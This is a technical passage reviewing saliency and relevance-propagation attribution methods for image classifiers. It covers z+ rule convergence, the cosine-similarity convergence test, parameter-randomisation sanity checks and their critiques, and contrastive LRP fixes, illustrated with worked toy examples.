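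| DeepLIFT | Both signs, two mixed streams | Rescale rule equals a gradient with altered slopes | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT without mixing | Two separate streams, each of one sign | Converges under the conditions for non-negative chains | Converges among the fastest |

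## How is convergence measured, and what was found?

Sixt and colleagues designed a test called cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to find where in the network the difference between classes disappears. Comparing the maps of two classes shows only whether a method is class-insensitive on a given image. CSC sends random vectors backwards through the network and tracks them layer by layer. It needs only the method's backward pass, so it also works for methods such as Guided Backprop that no single matrix can describe.

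### The CSC procedure

1. Run the network on an image and store the activations.
2. Choose a layer $k$ and draw two vectors $v$ and $w$ with independent standard normal entries, one entry per unit.
3. Put each vector in the place of the relevance at layer $k$ and send it back with the method's own rule. Call the results at a lower layer $r_l(v)$ and $r_l(w)$.
4. At every layer below $k$, compute the cosine similarity
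$$\frac{r_l(v)^T r_l(w)}{\|r_l(v)\|\,\|r_l(w)\|}.$$
5. Repeat with other vectors and other images, and take the median at each layer.

In a convolutional layer, step 4 compares the channels at each location separately, so a layer with 14×14 locations yields 196 cosines per pair of vectors.

The toy network is small enough that we can do this by hand. Suppose the random draw at the output gives $v=(0.5,-1.2)$ and $w=(1.1,0.3)$, which are about 83 degrees apart.

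| Rule | Cosine at the output | Hidden layer | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| z+ | 0.13 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

Under the z+ rule, the two vectors end up on almost the same line but point in opposite directions. This still counts as convergence, because a rank-1 chain determines the line but not the sign, so the cosine can be either +1 or −1.

When the backward pass is linear, the median cosine measures convergence only if we take absolute values first. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ flips the sign of the cosine, and a normal distribution makes $v$ and $-v$ equally likely, so signed cosines are distributed symmetrically around zero whether or not the chain converges. The formula that Sixt and colleagues print has no absolute value, yet they report medians close to +1 for linear rules such as z+. Their calculation almost certainly drops the sign at a step that the formula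 leaves out. In Guided Backprop, the backward ReLU treats $v$ and $-v$ differently, so this symmetry doesn't hold.

The number of channels also affects CSC. For two unrelated random vectors, the median absolute cosine is about 0.03 with 512 channels and 0.08 with 64, but 0.5 with the three colour channels of the input. CSC can therefore jump at the last step without any convergence, so the layers just above the input are more informative.

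### From cosines to singular values

The more direct measure is the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ of the chain's two largest singular values. Sixt and colleagues decided against it because the matrix would be large and its singular values would take a lot of computation. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 100,352 units and the input has 150,528 values, so the chain between them has about 15 billion entries for a single image. Storing it in single precision would take 60 gigabytes, whereas computing CSC takes two backward passes.

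Singular values are practical to compute if one only wants to compare the class maps of a linear method. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 backward passes per image, and the dot products between the resulting maps form a 1,000×1,000 matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. However, this doesn't show at which layer the classes merge.

We can also translate a CSC value into a singular value ratio. Suppose two directions dominate the chain, and the random vectors have components $(v_1,v_2)$ and $(w_1,w_2)$ along them. The results are $(\sigma_1v_1,\sigma_2v_2)$ and $(\sigma_1w_1,\sigma_2w_2)$, and if $\sigma_2$ is much smaller than $\sigma_1$, the angle between their lines is about

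$$\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\left|\frac{v_2}{v_1}-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right|.$$

For normal entries, the median of the absolute difference is exactly 2. Since the cosine of a small angle $\theta$ is about $1-\theta^2/2$,

$$1-\text{median CSC}\approx 2\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^2 .$$

A median of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a ratio of about 14, and a median of $1-10^{-6}$ to a ratio of about 1,400. Any further singular values widen the gap between the cosine and 1, so the true ratio must be larger than these figures. At 0.99, the leading direction already accounts for at least 99.5% of the sum of squared singular values, which means a participation ratio of about 1.01. (In a convolutional layer, all this applies to the part of the chain that leads to one location.)

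Sixt and colleagues also state a converse. If the chain is an $n\times m$ matrix with $n\le m$, and $n$ linearly independent vectors all come out with a cosine similarity of 1, then the chain has rank 1. This is wrong when $n$ is smaller than $m$. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

sends $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ to the same vector but has rank 2, because nobody has tested the third direction. The claim holds for $m$ independent vectors. The error is harmless in practice because the test uses random vectors, which have a component along every direction. If the rank is 2 or more, the probability that two of them land on exactly the same line is zero.

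### What a high cosine can hide

CSC uses random vectors to measure how much the chain lets maps differ, so it doesn't show whether the maps of two particular classes do differ. The stretch by 10 and 1 from the first section has a median CSC of about 0.98, but its two classes lie along the axes and their maps are at right angles. Conversely, if two of a classifier's 1,000 columns are equal, those two classes share a map even when random vectors stay well apart.

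CSC should understate how similar the z+ maps of two classes are, because it uses Gaussian vectors instead of real relevance vectors. Under the z+ rule, real relevance starts from a class score and passes through non-negative matrices, so all its entries have the same sign. Adding many nearly parallel columns with weights of one sign reinforces their common direction, while their differences partly cancel. With Gaussian weights, the common direction partly cancels too. If the differences between the columns are random, the gap between the cosine and 1 is smaller for real relevance vectors by a factor on the order of the layer's width.

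Comparing locations separately hides differences in where each class's relevance falls. In a stack of 1×1 convolutions, which converges only locally, the absolute cosine can reach 1 everywhere even when relevance is concentrated in the left half of the image for one class and the right half for another. A high CSC is strong evidence of local convergence, but only a comparison of whole maps can show that relevance also falls in the same places for different classes.

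Even between whole maps, a cosine similarity of 0.99 can hide an important difference. Suppose one map has 100×100 pixels that all have the value 1, and a second is the same except for a 7×7 patch with the value 3. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but if the patch lies on a dog's collar, only the second map marks the collar as especially important to the prediction. At a cosine of $1-10^{-6}$, a single pixel could differ by only about 14% if all the others stayed the same, which few people would notice. A method that stops at 0.99 therefore leaves room for much larger differences between maps than one that continues to within a millionth of 1.

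### Changing the class or the weights

Two other tests compare finished maps. The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on the same image. A logit is a class score before the network converts the scores to probabilities. Each map is supposed to explain the logit of its own class, so the two maps should differ.

The parameter-randomisation test compares two attribution maps for the same class, one from the trained network and one from the same network after some of its weights are reset to random values. The resets start at the last layer and move down one layer at a time until the whole network is random. If a map stays the same after a reset that changes the network's output, it can't be a faithful explanation of that output.

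Sixt and colleagues scored both tests with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from research on image quality. In its standard form, SSIM compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages

$$\frac{(2m_am_b+\epsilon_1)(2s_{ab}+\epsilon_2)}{(m_a^2+m_b^2+\epsilon_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+\epsilon_2)},$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means in the window, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ the variances, $s_{ab}$ the covariance, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Two windows that are both blank also score 1, which raises the score of sparse maps such as those of RectGrad.

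Inverting a map reverses the sign of its covariance with the original, so a map that changes only in sign can have a very low SSIM. This happened with Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP-α1β0, which start from the class score, because a random last layer can make that score negative. To account for this, Sixt and colleagues compared both the new map and its inverse with the original and kept the higher SSIM. This is reasonable because a rank-1 chain allows only the sign to change.

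The random-logit test is the most direct check for class insensitivity, because it compares whole maps and starts from the same vectors people use in practice. But it doesn't show where in the network the classes merge, and on its own it can't determine whether the method or the network is responsible, since the evidence for several classes may lie on the same object. Gradient maps can help separate these two explanations. If the gradient maps of two classes differ on an image and the z+ maps don't, the network distinguishes the classes near that image and the z+ rule has lost the distinction.

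The randomisation test is similar to CSC. Suppose we reset every layer from layer $l$ upwards in a plain feedforward network. The activations and weights below layer $l$ stay the same, so the backward matrices of those layers do too. Only the relevance vector that reaches them from above changes. Each stage of the test therefore sends two vectors through the same chain of backward matrices, one from the trained upper layers and one from the random ones. CSC does this with two Gaussian vectors.

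Unlike Gaussian vectors, which start nearly orthogonal, the two relevance vectors can be similar before they enter the lower chain. Under the z+ rule, both have entries of a single sign, so some of the similarity between the maps doesn't come from the lower layers.

### The 2018 randomisation results

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter-randomisation test in 2018 as a "sanity check" for saliency maps. According to Sixt and colleagues, the 2018 paper reported only Guided Backprop as failing. This result made the problem widely known but gave the impression that most modified backpropagation methods were unaffected.

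A software error also produced part of the published result. In the original figures, the maps from Guided Backprop did not change even when the randomisation reached the early layers. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with a coarse map of the regions relevant to a class. Sixt and colleagues got different maps, and confirmed that a bug in the original implementation caused the discrepancy.

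The correction doesn't change the main finding about Guided Backprop. In the new runs, its maps on VGG-16 still stay the same when the last layer is randomized. But they do depend on the early layers, which agrees with the experiments of Nie and colleagues. The 2018 figures are therefore not evidence that Guided Backprop ignores the whole network.

A later study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), also found that methods with a modified backward pass are invariant to the parameters of the higher layers, and concluded that they are ineffective for diagnosing a model with contaminated parameters. Human subjects in the study failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. So an attribution may not help people notice a defect even if it changes when the model breaks.

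### Results on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested three networks. The smallest has four convolutional and two dense layers and sorts the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers and has no skip connections, while ResNet-50 ends in a single dense layer and has skip connections and batch normalisation.

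The study used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, which gives 1,000 backward paths. To show that 200 images were enough, it reported 99% bootstrap intervals for the randomisation test. These intervals describe the variation between images, but not how much the result would vary if VGG-16 were trained again from a different starting point, because the study used only one network of each kind.

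Sixt and colleagues report that CSC reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT, though convergence was weaker for LRP-α5β4 on VGG-16. By the conversion above, a CSC of 0.99 means the largest singular value is at least 14 times the second. That ratio was only about 1.1 in the untrained 512-wide signed chain.

The z+ rule converged much more strongly. Its median CSC was above $1-10^{-6}$ even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, so the gap between the cosine and 1 must have shrunk at least tenfold per layer on average, and the singular value ratio must be above roughly 1,400. This is strong evidence against Arras, Osman and Samek's suggestion that convergence might matter only in very deep networks.

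Comparing whole maps divided the methods in much the same way. The converging methods produced almost the same map for the correct class and a random one, while the maps from the gradient methods and DeepLIFT changed. The CSC measurements had not tested this because they were taken at separate locations.

Sixt and colleagues used LRP-α1β0 on VGG-16 to make maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the photograph of a cat and a dog. They rescaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of its absolute values, was 0.000371, less than a tenth of one step on a 256-level grey scale (about 0.004). The difference would be invisible even if this figure were an average per pixel instead of a sum.

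In the map for "cat", the z+ rule gives the cat and the dog relevance of the same sign. A map for "cat" could correctly include the dog if the dog's pixels counted against "cat", but their relevance would then have the opposite sign. The rule also gives both animals the same relevance again when the class is "spaniel", which someone who saw only the map for "cat" couldn't notice.

In the abstract of the proceedings version, Sixt and colleagues write that the explanations of all the methods except DeepLIFT are "independent of the parameters of later layers". This is nearly true in practice for the z+ rule. It is too strong for a method whose cosine similarity levels off near 0.99, since a small part of the map can still depend on the later layers. The claim doesn't apply to LRP-z, and it applies only partly to LRP-α5β4 on VGG-16.

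### The top two classes

A comparison with a random class doesn't show how similar the maps are for classes that compete for the prediction. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared the maps of VGG-16's predicted class and its second-ranked class on 50 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took the absolute value of each map and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the maps rank the pixels by relevance. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

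The experiments tested six relevance rules. LRP-0 is the same rule as LRP-z, so on VGG-16 it equals gradient times input. The version of α2β1 differs slightly from the usual one because a unit that receives contributions of only one sign passes all its relevance to them, which keeps the total the same. In another rule, more active units send more of their relevance to positive contributions. The last two rules are forms of Sinkhorn propagation, a new rule derived from optimal transport.

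| Rule | Correlation between the top two classes | Share of negative relevance | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.76 | 50% | 0.053 |
| z+ | 1.00 | 0% | 0.431 |
| α2β1, adjusted | 1.00 | 20% | 0.431 |
| Weights set by activity | 1.00 | 0% | 0.419 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions only | 1.00 | 0% | 0.329 |
| Sinkhorn, both signs | 1.00 | 2% | 0.427 |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 |

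The correlations come from 50 photographs and the other two columns from a separate set of 200. Since the table rounds to two decimals, 1.00 means at least 0.995. If $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation and $N$ the number of pixels, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a pixel's rank is

$$N\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{6}} .$$

At 0.76 a pixel typically moves by 20% of the ranking when the class changes. At 0.995 it moves by less than 3%.

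The second-ranked class can be similar to the first, such as another breed of spaniel, so even a faithful method might give similar maps for both. A correlation of 1.00 would therefore be weak evidence on its own. It is informative because LRP-0 gives 0.76 on the same photographs, which shows that the network's derivatives differ between the two classes.

The figure for LRP-0 may understate this difference. A pixel that counts for one class and equally strongly against the other has the same absolute value in both maps, and half of the relevance under LRP-0 is negative. Taking absolute values loses no information for z+, because all its relevance has the same sign. Both LRP-0 maps also include the pixel's value as a factor, which tends to make their rankings more alike.

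The result for α2β1 agrees with the convergence that Sixt and colleagues observed for the usual version of that rule. A fifth of the relevance is negative, but the ranking of the pixels still hardly depends on the class, so negative values alone don't make a map class-sensitive.

Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the correlations to the fact that, under the five class-insensitive rules, the class enters only through the output layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of the gradient. Attribution rules differ in whether the matrices below the output layer preserve the difference between the classes. Convergence would explain the class insensitivity that Gibaru and Nyiri found, but they didn't measure singular values or CSC, so their experiment doesn't show how it arises.

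The last column of the table shows why a common kind of benchmark doesn't reveal the problem. Gibaru and Nyiri divided each image into patches of 16×16 pixels and blurred them one by one, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. Each order gives a curve of the class score, and the perturbation score is the area between the two curves. It is high if blurring the supposedly relevant patches lowers the class score sooner than blurring the others.

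By this measure, z+ does far better than LRP-0, which is barely better than a random map. LRP-0's positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch, so its patch totals are a poor guide to which patches matter. A z+ map covers the object, and blurring the object lowers the predicted class's score. Blurring would probably lower the second-ranked class's score too, but the benchmark doesn't measure that. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that such tests favor maps that cover the object. A method can therefore score well even if its map is almost the same for every class.

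## Do the randomisation tests prove the method at fault?

Blurring tests and randomisation tests rank attribution methods in nearly opposite orders. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran both tests on ResNet-50 and two other ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images. Guided Backprop did poorly when they randomised weights. But when they blurred the 30 image patches with the highest scores in each map, Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

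Binder and colleagues trace the disagreement to the randomisation test. The usual argument is that randomising the later layers changes how the network decides, so a method whose map stays the same must be ignoring those layers and can't explain the decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, went further and concluded that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process".

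The blurring results alone don't refute this argument, because a map that covers the object does well even if it is the same for every class. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Sixt and colleagues note that in a benchmark that retrains the network after removing the highest-scoring pixels, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients do equally badly, and worse than a random baseline. The objections to the randomisation test itself are more serious.

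### What randomisation leaves intact

Binder and colleagues randomised single convolutions in a ResNet-34 and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores stayed correlated because the skip connections carry the signal past the random weights. They also computed LRP maps for one of these cases, and the maps hardly changed. A map that changed completely would have been wrong here, because the network still behaved much as before.

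This is a sound objection to randomising one layer at a time, but it doesn't carry over to the cascading test, which starts at the output. Suppose the last part of the network computes

$$f_k=u_k^T\,(h+g(h)),$$

where $g$ is a residual branch and $u_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$. Randomising $g$ leaves the term $u_k^Th$ intact. Randomising $u_k$ first, as the cascade does, changes both terms. And VGG-16, where the z+ rule also fails the test, has no skip connections.

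Another of their arguments applies to any network. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. This is true, but it can explain only limited similarity between the maps. If 30% of the image is blank in both maps and the rest is unrelated, the SSIM is about 0.3, because blank windows count as identical. For the SSIM to be close to 1, almost the whole image would have to be irrelevant, including the object.

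In their supporting experiment, they kept the trained weights of a VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised those above it with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stood out both before and after randomisation, while a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the later layers, showed a similar pattern. But they used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1 to 0.01, and this rule approaches z+ as $\gamma$ grows. If the chain of lower layers had nearly converged, it would also give similar maps whatever signal came from above, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

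Random weights also tend to preserve differences in activation. Suppose the activations in one group of $n_L$ units are at least $K$ times as large as those in another group of $n_S$ units, and the next layer gives all of them random normal weights with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac1K\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right).$$

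This follows from a theorem that Binder and colleagues state in terms of the Cauchy distribution. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, the probability is 3%, but it rises to 25% if the group with small activations has 100 times as many units. They conclude that regions with large activations will usually dominate a map whether or not the layers above are random.

The theorem concerns the size of contributions, but random weights can still change their signs. Suppose four units have activations 10, 10, 1 and 1, and a class has the weights $(1,-1,1,1)$ before randomisation and $(1,1,-1,1)$ after it. The contributions are then $(10,-10,1,1)$ and $(10,10,-1,1)$, which have identical absolute values but a cosine similarity of 0. If we drop the negative contributions, as the z+ rule does, the similarity is 0.71. Preserved activations can therefore explain why a map stays bright in the same places,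 but a map that keeps the signs can still change.

Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst when the test uses absolute values. They cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients failed the cascading test with absolute values and passed it with signed ones.

### Noise and the attempts to repair the test

SSIM is close to zero whenever two maps are uncorrelated. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, uncorrelated maps have the lowest expected score. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.01 in each window and the usual constant $\epsilon_2=0.0009$, the bound in their theorem is 0.04. A method that filled its maps with random numbers would therefore pass the randomisation test almost perfectly.

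Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good scores. Independent noise only lowers the similarity between maps, so it can help a useless method pass but can't produce the near-perfect similarity of z+ maps. The objection therefore weakens the case for the gradient without defending the z+ rule. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map at all, but they object to using it to rank methods that pass.

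Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One of these, the smooth version, averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The SSIM of the gradient methods rose strongly, while that of LRP-z+ and Guided Backprop hardly changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference. If the averaging removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

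They also randomised the network from the first layer upwards, so that no trained features remained below the random layers. This deals with the objection about preserved features, but it also changes the input to every later layer, so the test no longer isolates the influence of those layers.

Their efficient version randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's histogram rises, instead of using similarity scores. They tried ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so moving all the relevance from a cat to a dog could leave the entropy unchanged. A method that depends only on the early layers can also pass, because this version randomises those layers too.

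### Does the result depend on the task?

In a photograph with one centred object, the correct map for a trained network highlights the object. An untrained convolutional network may also respond mainly to the object, so the two maps can be similar even if the method is faithful to both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the task determines both the trained weights and the test images.

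They designed tasks in which an untrained network should highlight the wrong thing. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and a second to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. For a third task, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the picture that came from a fixed group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

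Guided Backprop passed in every case. Its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those for random networks. This is good evidence against the claim that it is independent of the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites the study to argue that failing the test on particular tasks doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights.

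Yona and Greenfeld's experiments don't show that Guided Backprop depends on the later layers. They compared trained networks with completely random ones, and a map that depends only on the early layers can pass that comparison. In the espresso task, the maps for the same label covered both pictures before fine-tuning and only the espresso afterwards. So the baboon disappeared from the maps because the weights changed, and these may have included weights in early layers that stopped passing on its features. Testing the later layers would require randomising only those layers, or comparing the same network's maps for the two pictures' labels. The study also covers only Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, so it doesn't directly test the z+ rule.

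Sixt and colleagues agree that the problem is hard to see on common datasets, because most images in them contain a single class of object. They accept that class insensitivity may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, the disease affects the whole brain and local features are enough to predict it, so a map has little conflicting evidence to separate.

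### Tests that leave the weights alone

CSC and the random-logit test avoid most of these objections because they change only the vector sent backwards. Both tests use the whole forward pass, so it doesn't matter how much of it would survive randomisation.

In the random-logit test, the converging methods had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. SSIM may exaggerate the differences between noisy gradient maps. But gradients are exact derivatives, so any difference between two of them reflects a real difference in how the scores respond to the input. CSC doesn't use SSIM, and noise that differed between the two vectors would only make convergence harder to detect.

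The task can still affect these tests, since it shapes the weights and determines which images are available. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on the same trained networks and images DeepLIFT converged only without mixing.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why maps change little when the weights are randomised. They class Guided Backprop, RectGrad and the z+ rule as negative filtering rules. These rules drop terms from the backward pass in a way that raises the dot product between the signal and the layer's activations, so the map resembles the input whatever the weights in the layers above.

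In a ReLU network without biases, the dot product of the gradient signal and the activations is the same at every layer. Guided Backprop deletes negative entries from the signal. Because activations after a ReLU are never negative, this can raise the dot product but never lower it. In the toy network, it raises the dot product for class B from 2 to 3 and the cosine similarity between the map and the input from 0.45 to 0.95.

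A larger dot product doesn't guarantee a better match, because the map may also grow in other directions. Suppose the input is $(1,0)$, two units have weights $(1,10)$ and $(0.1,10)$, and the backward signal is $(1,-1)$. The gradient is $(0.9,0)$, which points along the input. Guided Backprop gives $(1,10)$, whose cosine similarity with the input is only 0.10. The proof of image recovery assumes that weights have no preferred direction because of cases like this, where both weight vectors point mostly in the vertical direction.

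To extend the argument to deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues prove that a signal proportional to the activations gives a better match with the input than a random one. The theorem assumes that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and it then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the weight vectors have length 1, the best possible cosine similarity is $\|h\|/\|x\|$, where $h$ holds the layer's activations. A layer can't have more orthogonal weight vectors than inputs. If it has equally many and the ReLU removes half of the squared length, the limit is about 0.71. The image recovery proof needs many more filters than inputs, so the two results can't both hold exactly for the same layer.

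The rank-1 account implies that every class leads to the same map, but it doesn't predict what that map looks like. The alignment account predicts that the map resembles the input, and more closely as more layers use the filtering rule. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by applying each rule to the top layers and the ordinary derivative to the rest. The map's cosine similarity with the input rose as they extended the rule downwards, in both random and trained networks. The alignment account also covers Guided Backprop and RectGrad, which have no chain of non-negative matrices.

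However, the match with the input was much weaker in the trained network, which limits how much alignment can explain. If two maps each have a cosine similarity of $a$ with the input, their similarity to each other is only guaranteed to be at least $2a^2-1$. This is 0.62 for $a=0.9$ and about 0 for $a=0.71$. To guarantee a similarity of 0.99 between the maps, $a$ would have to be at least 0.997. Such a close match is unlikely, because Zheng and colleagues report that maps from trained networks lose colour and background. Something else must make the maps for different classes show the same altered version of the image.

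Convergence does this for the z+ rule. It also explains why the z+ chain maps the vectors in CSC, which have entries of both signs, to almost the same line. The definition of negative filtering doesn't cover this result, because when a unit's relevance is negative, dropping the negative weights removes positive terms from the dot product and lowers it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the argument about large activations. At various layers of a trained VGG-16, they sent back only the largest 10% of the activations, then only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. The resulting maps differed noticeably when sent from low layers, but the difference disappeared when they were sent from high layers. They reasonably infer that large activations do not make the maps insensitive. The experiment also resembles CSC, since it sends two non-overlapping vectors through the same network and the difference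 vanishes after enough layers. But it is weaker evidence of convergence than CSC, because they measured how well each map matched the input, and two different maps can match it equally well.

The two accounts are compatible. In both, the problem comes from the loss of negative terms, and in a wide random network both rely on averaging over many units. Sixt and colleagues themselves say that Guided Backprop fails differently from the linear rules. The accounts would conflict only if convergence meant that no change to the upper layers could affect the map, which the weight-removal experiment refutes, or if resemblance to the input fully explained class insensitivity.

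### Which claims depend on the randomisation test

| Claim | Evidence that doesn't require randomising weights | Standing without the randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
| z+ maps hardly depend on the class | Convergence proof, CSC, comparisons between classes | Well supported |
| Lost cancellations can cause convergence | DeepLIFT with and without mixing | Well supported |
| Guided Backprop maps hardly depend on the class | CSC, comparisons between classes | Supported by experiments, but not proved for trained networks |
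| Guided Backprop is independent of the model | None | Contradicted by the custom tasks |
| Gradient maps are more faithful than LRP maps in general | Gradient maps change with the class, but LRP does better in blurring tests | Unresolved |

The z+ rule fails the randomisation test because its attributions converge. Randomising the upper layers leaves the matrices of the layers below unchanged, and the product of those matrices is nearly rank 1.

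## Can the converging methods be repaired?

Subtracting one attribution map from another can recover the class information. For example, three layers of the positive matrix $A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ turn the starting vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. Their difference, $(1,-1)$, is 1/27 as long as their sum. After ten layers the difference is still $(1,-1)$, but it is 1/59,049 as long as the sum.

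Numerical precision limits this subtraction. After fifteen layers the first result is $(7174454,\,7174453)$, and subtraction still gives $(1,-1)$. After sixteen, the exact entries are 21,523,361 and 21,523,360, which single precision rounds to the same number, so subtracting the two maps gives zero. Double precision postpones the first rounding error to layer 35.

Wide layers reach the limit sooner. In the simulated VGG-16 chain, the cosine between columns was indistinguishable from 1 after about 7 multiplications. But the gap between a cosine and 1 is about half the square of the angle, so at a gap of $10^{-16}$ the columns still differ by about one part in $10^8$. Double precision keeps about eight digits of that difference, while single precision loses it.

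### Subtracting maps

Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP in 2018 to make z+ maps more class-sensitive. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the method computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; n(r(y_k))-n(r(y_{\neg k}))\bigr),$$

where $r(y_k)$ is the z+ map for the score of class $k$, $r(y_{\neg k})$ is the map for all the other scores together, and $n$ divides a map by its sum.

This normalisation suits the z+ rule well. Its columns sum to 1, so a converged chain is close to $c\,\mathbf 1^T$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Two normalised starting vectors have a difference $d$ whose entries sum to zero, so $c\,\mathbf 1^Td=0$ and the dominant direction cancels. Subtracting the average column $m_l$ from every column of a layer's matrix doesn't affect the result either, because

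$$(Z_l^+-m_l\mathbf 1^T)\,d=Z_l^+d .$$

The matrix in brackets has both positive and negative entries, so the contrast between two classes effectively passes through a signed chain, even though every $Z_l^+$ is non-negative.

In the toy network, the normalised z+ maps are $(5/7,2/7)$ for A and $(2/3,1/3)$ for B, and their difference is $(1/21,-1/21)$. The signs correctly indicate that the first feature favours A and the second favours B, since gradient times input gives $(6,-1)$ for the difference between the two scores. The proportions are wrong because a difference between normalised maps must sum to zero.

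Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues published in the same year, changes only the last dense layer. It takes the usual z+ column for the class and subtracts a second column computed the same way from the negated weights. For B, the contributions of 3 and −1 become $(1,-1,0)$ at the hidden layer and $(-1/3,1/3)$ at the input. When a class has contributions of both signs, the difference again sums to zero and the dominant direction cancels.

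Sixt and colleagues accept that this increases class sensitivity but object that the underlying chain still converges. They note that contrastive LRP, without the maximum, closely resembles the tiny difference they found between the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also predict that contrastive Excitation Backprop would become globally class-insensitive again in a network with more dense layers.

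The chain still converges, but the prediction doesn't follow from that. The contrast has no component for the dominant direction to amplify, so it can lose its class information only if the remaining directions also converge. In wide random dense layers, the remainder resembles a signed random chain, whose leading singular values hardly separate over sixteen layers. Trained layers could behave differently. The CSC curves that Sixt and colleagues give in this discussion are for composite rules, so they don't show whether trained layers do.

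### What subtraction cannot recover

The objection is much stronger for convolutions. Take two locations with two channels each and apply $A$ at both. Suppose the starting vectors are $(3,0,1,0)$ for one class and $(0,1,0,3)$ for the other. After three layers they become

$$(42,39,14,13)\quad\text{and}\quad(13,14,39,42),$$

and their difference is $(29,25,-25,-29)$. The first location favours the first class and the second location favours the other. At each location, however, the channel pattern is now close to $(1,1)$ or its negative, although the starting differences were $(3,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$. Subtraction cancels the total over the whole image, but each location still has a total of its own, and the local dominant direction acts on that.

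Overlapping kernels don't remove the problem. If each location also receives a tenth of its neighbour's signal, the full matrix has eigenvalues 3.3, 2.7, 1.1 and 0.9. Subtraction removes the first direction, $(1,1,1,1)$. The largest remaining direction, $(1,1,-1,-1)$, only contrasts the two locations. Each layer shrinks the channel detail to about 41% of its previous size relative to this contrast. A contrastive map can therefore show which part of an image favours a class while losing the detail within that part.

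Subtraction also cannot recover information that the z+ rule discards. In the toy network, class B has weights of 1 and −1 on the two active hidden units. Suppose a third class, C, has weights of 1 and 0. The z+ rule drops the −1, so both classes have the normalised map $(2/3,1/3)$ and their contrast is zero. Gradient times input distinguishes them, giving $(0,2)$ for B and $(2,1)$ for C. Contrastive Excitation Backprop also separates them because it uses the negative contributions in the last layer, but it would miss the same kind of difference in any earlier layer.

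Errors are harmless as long as both maps share them. If each entry of $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$ had an independent error of 1%, each entry of their difference would have an error of about 19%. After ten layers, the error would be over 400 times as large as the difference. Averaging the two maps over different noisy copies of the image could introduce independent errors, so both should use the same copies. Rounding errors grow in a similar way, but one can subtract the starting vectors first and reset the difference's total to zero after every layer.

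The normalisation can also cause problems. If the other classes score 5 and −4.9, dividing by their sum gives them weights of 50 and −49, so the second map depends mostly on the small difference between those two classes.
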